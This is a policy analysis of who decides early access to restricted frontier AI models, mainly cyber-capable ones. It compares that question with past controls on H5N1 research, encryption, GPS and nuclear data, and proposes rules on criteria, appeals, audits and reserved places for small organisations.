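The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) sets precise conditions for access today, though the rules of the 1950s may have been different. For most information classified as Confidential, the lower level, an applicant only has to show that it could use the information in its business, while for Secret information it has to show a need. Companies that want data on uranium enrichment must also have the necessary skills and money and be free of foreign control. Nobody can get weapons designs this way. Foreign citizens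 and foreign companies can't apply, and a permit holder's employees still need individual security clearances.

Permit holders must also follow rules meant to protect competition. Those with access to enrichment data must report to the government every quarter and, if it asks, license related inventions to others at a reasonable price. The published rules for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes contain no comparable duty to share.

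Companies had less need for the permits as the government declassified nuclear information. In 1956 it was already working to release the information essential for civilian power reactors. Individual permits expire unless their holders renew them, but the regulation has no end date. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would add conditional expiry dates to many old regulations, including this one. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew its fast-track version by July but left an ordinary proposal pending.

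The permits excluded foreigners and made applicants pay for clearances and other services. The wider secrecy law also affected people who had never asked for access. In 1979, a court blocked the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Pierce notes that the government dropped the case after someone else published the information.

### Who held the power?

| Restriction | Who decided | Who got early or full access | Criteria | How long | What ended it | Main cost |
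|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Journals and authors, on a public board's advice | Nobody, because no channel existed | "Legitimate need", never defined | Just over four months | Revised papers, no workable channel | Delayed data, research paused for a year |
| Flu virus samples | WHO's member states | Laboratories in WHO's network | Published | Since 2011 | Still in force | Years of negotiation |
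| Cryptography papers | Authors, on the NSA's advice | The NSA | Voluntary, with a published procedure | Trial from about 1981 | Weak cooperation, according to Pierce | Fear of censorship |
| Encryption exports | US government | Banks, American subsidiaries, later others | Case by case, then published rules | About fifty years | Online trade, open source, Congress | Weaker security for ordinary users |
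| GPS accuracy | US president and military | The military | Military use | About ten years | Regional blocking, civilian demand | Poorer navigation |
| Nuclear data | Atomic Energy Commission | US companies with permits | Published | Since the 1950s | Partly declassification | Foreigners excluded, cost of clearances |
| Frontier AI models | Developers, joined by the US government | Selected companies and agencies | Companies' rules partly public, government's secret | About two to five months for Mythos Preview | Rival models, wider release | Other defenders had to wait |

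In most of these cases, a public body either had the power to restrict release or published the rules. Neither was true when Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing.

The H5N1 papers are a partial exception, because the authors and two journals made the final decision. The NSA's review also left the decision to authors. But in both cases a public body gave a reasoned opinion that the researchers could reject, and the biosecurity board also published the objections of its dissenting members. When Anthropic turns down an applicant, no outside body gives an opinion that either side could use.

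Controls on encryption show that governments can use their power badly. The 1992 agreement covered only two algorithms, both trade secrets of the company that negotiated it. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts could not review decisions to class products as munitions. For years, officials put surveillance ahead of users' security, and they gave way only under pressure from industry and Congress. The same could happen with AI, especially because the US government's framework for early access is still secret, unlike the rules for nuclear permits.

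AI is developing faster than any of these earlier technologies did. Mythos Preview lost its lead on some tests in less time than the biosecurity board took to change its mind about two papers. Eight years passed between the 40-bit agreement and the new encryption rules, long enough for many generations of AI models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that normal American rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Officials would therefore need general rules in place before a particular model appears.

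Models also differ in how easily people can copy them. A recipient of the full H5N1 methods could have passed them on, which is why the WHO group couldn't find a safe way to share them. Under structured access, users never get a copy of the AI model, and the developer can change the service much as the military could change the GPS signal. This makes selective access much more practical for AI than it was for biology. Open-weight models are more like PGP, because nobody can recall the copies.

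The law may treat encryption code and AI model weights differently, however. A student named Daniel Bernstein persuaded two courts that he had a free-speech right to publish encryption code, but the case ended without a binding ruling. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could have banned the book containing PGP.

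AI's many uses make a long restriction harder to sustain. The H5N1 methods mattered to a small number of laboratories, and nuclear data to perhaps a few thousand companies. Encryption and GPS had millions of potential users, and commercial demand helped to end both restrictions. People use frontier models for far more purposes than either, so developers and governments will face strong pressure to release them. They could respond by restricting more selectively, as the military did when it stopped degrading the GPS signal everywhere once it could block it in one region. Filters like those in Fable 5 are meant to block only dangerous requests, but they are much less reliable than switching off a signal.

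## What rules would make early access accountable to the public?

Most people who want to reform early access accept that someone must sometimes keep a dangerous model from the public. They object to private companies choosing users under rules that rejected applicants can't read or challenge. They disagree mainly about who should write better rules and how much power that body should have over developers.

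### Who has proposed what?

Aspen Digital wants a public debate to settle a common standard, which it calls Responsible Advanced Access. The standard would answer five questions: who is eligible, what members must do in return, in what order organisations get access, who coordinates the process, and who defines the rules and the penalties for misuse. An organisation could qualify if its failure would endanger the public, the economy or national security, or if its technology makes it likely to find something useful. Aspen Digital argues that the standard needs no new licensing system. Doing without one would make the standard quicker to adopt, but a developer could also ignore it without breaking any law.

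RUSI favours shared standards too, partly because they would protect developers from political pressure. Each company now negotiates with the US government on its own, and a company that officials have just declared a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a request. With an agreed standard, it could point to terms that its competitors also follow. RUSI also objects that "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify which version of a model the partner gets, for what purpose or for how long. RUSI would define access by established security principles, such as giving people only the access a task requires and setting a date when it expires. It concedes that standards bodies are slow, so it would start with a shared vocabulary and published criteria and leave formal standards for later.

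Toh and Jain would let regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each AI system to one of three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, registered users could use stronger ones for research and development, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. The regulator would assess a system's capability, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and the consequences of failure in its field, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A developer therefore couldn't make a powerful hacking model freely available by calling it educational. To get a frontier system, an organisation would have to meet conditions including a legitimate need and adequate safeguards. These conditions would keep out unsuitable applicants, but they wouldn't determine which of two qualifying hospitals should get access.

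OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, the plan would require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but the plan leaves deployment decisions with the companies. OpenAI would have to explain more about the safety of its models, but it would not have to explain which customers it admits first.

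*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the unpublished US framework. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argues that officials could keep their test methods classified and still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export rules worked this way when they stated the permitted length of encryption keys. Under De Mooy's proposal, each review would end in release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law, and officials would give written reasons. De Mooy considers the list of approved organisations the least examined part of the process and potentially the most consequential. Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand have also asked the administration for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026).

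### What is Congress considering?

Congress has focused on whether models are safe to release. In July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. Their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

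Three stronger bills were under discussion in early December. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before the release of any advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use.
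- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time today's models will be out of date.

None of the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe would determine who receives a model first. A regulator that can block a release might be able to demand fair access rules as a condition, but Congress would be wise to write that condition into the law. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a president's restriction on a model. The European Union has powers to inspect models, but these don't help a European hospital or bank that wants to use one.

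### Nine rules and their costs

These proposals, and the complaints of those left out, suggest nine concrete rules:

| Rule | Harm it addresses | Cost in speed or secrecy | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Arbitrary choices | Impostors learn what to fake | Regulator or independent body |
| Open application | Access through connections | Time to sort more requests | Auditor |
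| Reasons and appeal | Uncorrected mistakes and favouritism | Days or weeks for each case | Independent reviewer, then courts |
| List of members | Secret favours | Thieves learn who has the model | Regulator |
| End date | A temporary privilege that becomes permanent | Possible release before defenders are ready | Regulator, under a statute |
| Reserved places | Large companies crowd out small institutions and researchers | More members to vet and help | Government, as a condition of funding |
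| Duty to share findings | Others stay exposed to flaws that members know about | Risk of leaks, more reports for maintainers | Developer, through its contracts |
| Limits on commercial use | Members gain at competitors' expense | Slower launch of useful products | Developer and competition authorities |
| Outside audit | Nobody can check the other eight | Auditors see confidential files | Regulator that certifies the auditors |

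Published criteria and open applications should come first, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have both for most of their tiers. The criteria need to be precise enough for two reviewers to reach the same decision. "Maintains software that a million people depend on" would be precise enough, unlike OpenAI's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem."

Appeals have to be fast, because if a head start lasts four months, a 30-day appeal uses up a quarter of it. A limit of ten working days, with a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, would be more useful than a full hearing. De Mooy would require officials to give their reasons, withholding only narrowly defined national security details, and to explain how to get a restriction lifted. The proposal is for developers whose models the government restricts, but organisations refused a model need the same information.

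An end date can apply to the government's review or to the restricted release that follows. De Mooy wants a maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This limit is sensible because a slow agency shouldn't be able to block a model by doing nothing. Requiring general release at the end of the restricted period would be riskier. If Anthropic had promised in April to sell Mythos Preview to everyone after 60 days, it would have had to do so in early June, when it still lacked safeguards it considered strong enough. A better rule would require the developer either to admit more users on the end date or to publish its reasons for waiting.

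De Mooy warns that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access, but neither De Mooy nor Aspen Digital proposes reserving places for them. Suppose a programme with 200 members reserved 10% of its places. Twenty hospitals could take them, but many would lack the staff to use the model. If the places went instead to 20 non-profit testing groups that each served 50 hospitals, they could help 1,000 hospitals. Some places should also go to people who study AI itself, because they have no equivalent of the cyber programmes. Toh and Jain would require that auditors and outside testers have access to both upper tiers of their scheme.

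Aspen Digital points out that finding flaws faster raises infrastructure operators' costs in the short run, while developers have to pay for vetting and oversight. It expects governments will need to help, as they eventually did with vulnerability disclosure.

A duty to share findings would most help organisations that run the same software as a member. Members should also have to propose a fix where they can, or the duty will mainly add to the volunteers' backlog. Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announces legislation that would let AI companies, researchers and others share more information about AI security threats. The bill could help if legal worries are keeping companies quiet, but a company that sees an advantage in silence could still choose not to share.

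Limits on commercial use are the hardest of the nine to enforce, because staff can't forget what they have learned. A total ban would also be harmful, since a security company that finds a new kind of attack should add protection to its products immediately. The rule could target narrower abuses, such as a bank discovering a serious flaw in a listed company's software and selling that company's shares before anyone else knows. There is no public evidence that a member has done this, but a contract could forbid it with little harm to security.

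### What should an auditor check?

Independent audits have the widest support. OpenAI wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and has backed a measure that would require such audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The companies in the White House accord have also agreed to hire auditors.

An audit of a company's safety work may not cover how it chooses its partners. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tied its audits to "catastrophic risk", which the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor using that definition would check whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but would have no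 reason to ask why one bank got the model before another.

An auditor checking access decisions would need the applications as well as the list of members. It could compare 100 qualified applicants that already buy the developer's services with 100 that don't. If the developer admitted 80 of the customers and only 40 of the others, it would have to explain the difference. The auditor could also check how long applicants waited and whether members reported the flaws they found.

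Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July bill would address this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.

The government's decisions need checking too. De Mooy wants it to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the procedure would expire unless Congress renewed it. The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models, although CAISI's results for Kimi K3 came out in July.

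### Would published lists help attackers?

Publishing a list of members could show a thief where to look for a dangerous model. It could also show criminals which hospitals and utilities are not on the list and so probably have weaker defences. These are reasonable worries about publishing names, but they apply much less to publishing the criteria for choosing members. Aspen Digital makes a similar distinction, arguing that computer security benefited from openness about the disclosure process and not from exposing the flaws themselves.

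Detailed criteria help impostors a little. A criminal who reads that Anthropic accepts a business registration at least a year old can register a company and wait a year. Reviewers can counter this by checking things that are hard to fake, such as a record of published flaws, and by keeping secret the signs of fraud they look for.

Anthropic and Microsoft have both named members of their programmes. Naming large companies adds little danger, because spies would already have guessed that companies like Google and JPMorganChase were worth attacking. The risk is greater for a three-person testing firm or a volunteer maintainer, whose laptop may be the easiest way to reach the model.

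A developer could therefore name large members immediately and small ones after the head start ends. Until then, it could publish the number of members in each sector and country, while a regulator or auditor held the full list. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a programme had 30 banks and no water utilities, but an attacker would learn almost nothing about which logins to steal.

### Company, agency or independent body?

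| | Company | Government agency | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model best, but not every sector's software | Has intelligence on attackers, but may lack AI staff | Can recruit from several fields, but depends on others for access |
| Conflict of interest | Wants revenue and useful partners | May want flaws for spying, or own shares in a developer | Depends on who funds it and sits on it |
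| Abuse of power | Limited to its own models | Can affect every developer in the country | Limited if it can't block a release |
| Speed | Days for simple cases | Unpredictable | Slow to set up, then perhaps days or weeks |

Toh and Jain compare similar options for assigning their tiers. They consider developers fast but their decisions unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse, so they recommend an independent evaluation body. For international rules, they want a body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards of the internet. This analogy is a little optimistic, because companies follow internet standards to make their products work together, while a developer can sell its model without following anyone else's access rules.

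An independent body wouldn't automatically be neutral either. Aspen Digital suggests using existing groups in which government and industry work together, but the large companies in such groups may be early-access members themselves. They would then help decide whether their competitors get access. The body would need members from hospitals, small firms and open-source projects, and a rule that nobody votes on a competitor's application.

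The best arrangement probably divides the work among three parties. An independent body could write the criteria and hear appeals without having to handle thousands of applications. The companies could make the first decision on each application, since they have the staff and can watch how people use the model. The government could warn the companies about particular applicants and enforce the rules by law. The three parties could blame each other for a refusal, so every refusal should name the party that made it.

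### A hospital network is refused

Suppose a regional network of nine hospitals has four people working on security. Large suppliers maintain most of its software, but a contractor wrote the program that sends laboratory results to the wards. The network owns that program's code, and nobody in an early-access programme is looking for flaws in it. The network applies for access to a model that can test its systems by attacking them, and is refused.

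If a company rejects the network under rules like Anthropic's in December, the network has no right to an explanation, but it can apply again after seven days. The company may have thought that four people couldn't supervise the model safely, or that a hospital's main business has too little to do with security. The network can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether to hire someone or give up. A duty to give reasons would make the company state the problem, and it might then suggest scanning the laboratory program with a product such as Claude Security instead.

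A government agency might know something the company doesn't, for instance that a criminal group has already stolen passwords from the network. Officials could then have good reasons both to refuse and to keep their source secret. They could still tell the network to replace its passwords and apply again, but under the June order it has no enforceable right even to that advice. A law could let the network go to court, but the case would probably outlast the head start. Asking its senator for help might be faster, but that would favour hospitals with political connections.

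An independent body would compare the refusal with the published criteria and decide within ten working days. It might agree that the network can't supervise the model, but find that the laboratory program needs testing and that nobody else will do it. It could then assign the testing to a group with a reserved place, which would give the network a list of flaws and proposed patches. The network would still need someone to install the patches. This would work only if the company had agreed to follow the body's decisions or a law required it to. Otherwise the body could only publish its opinion, as the biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers.
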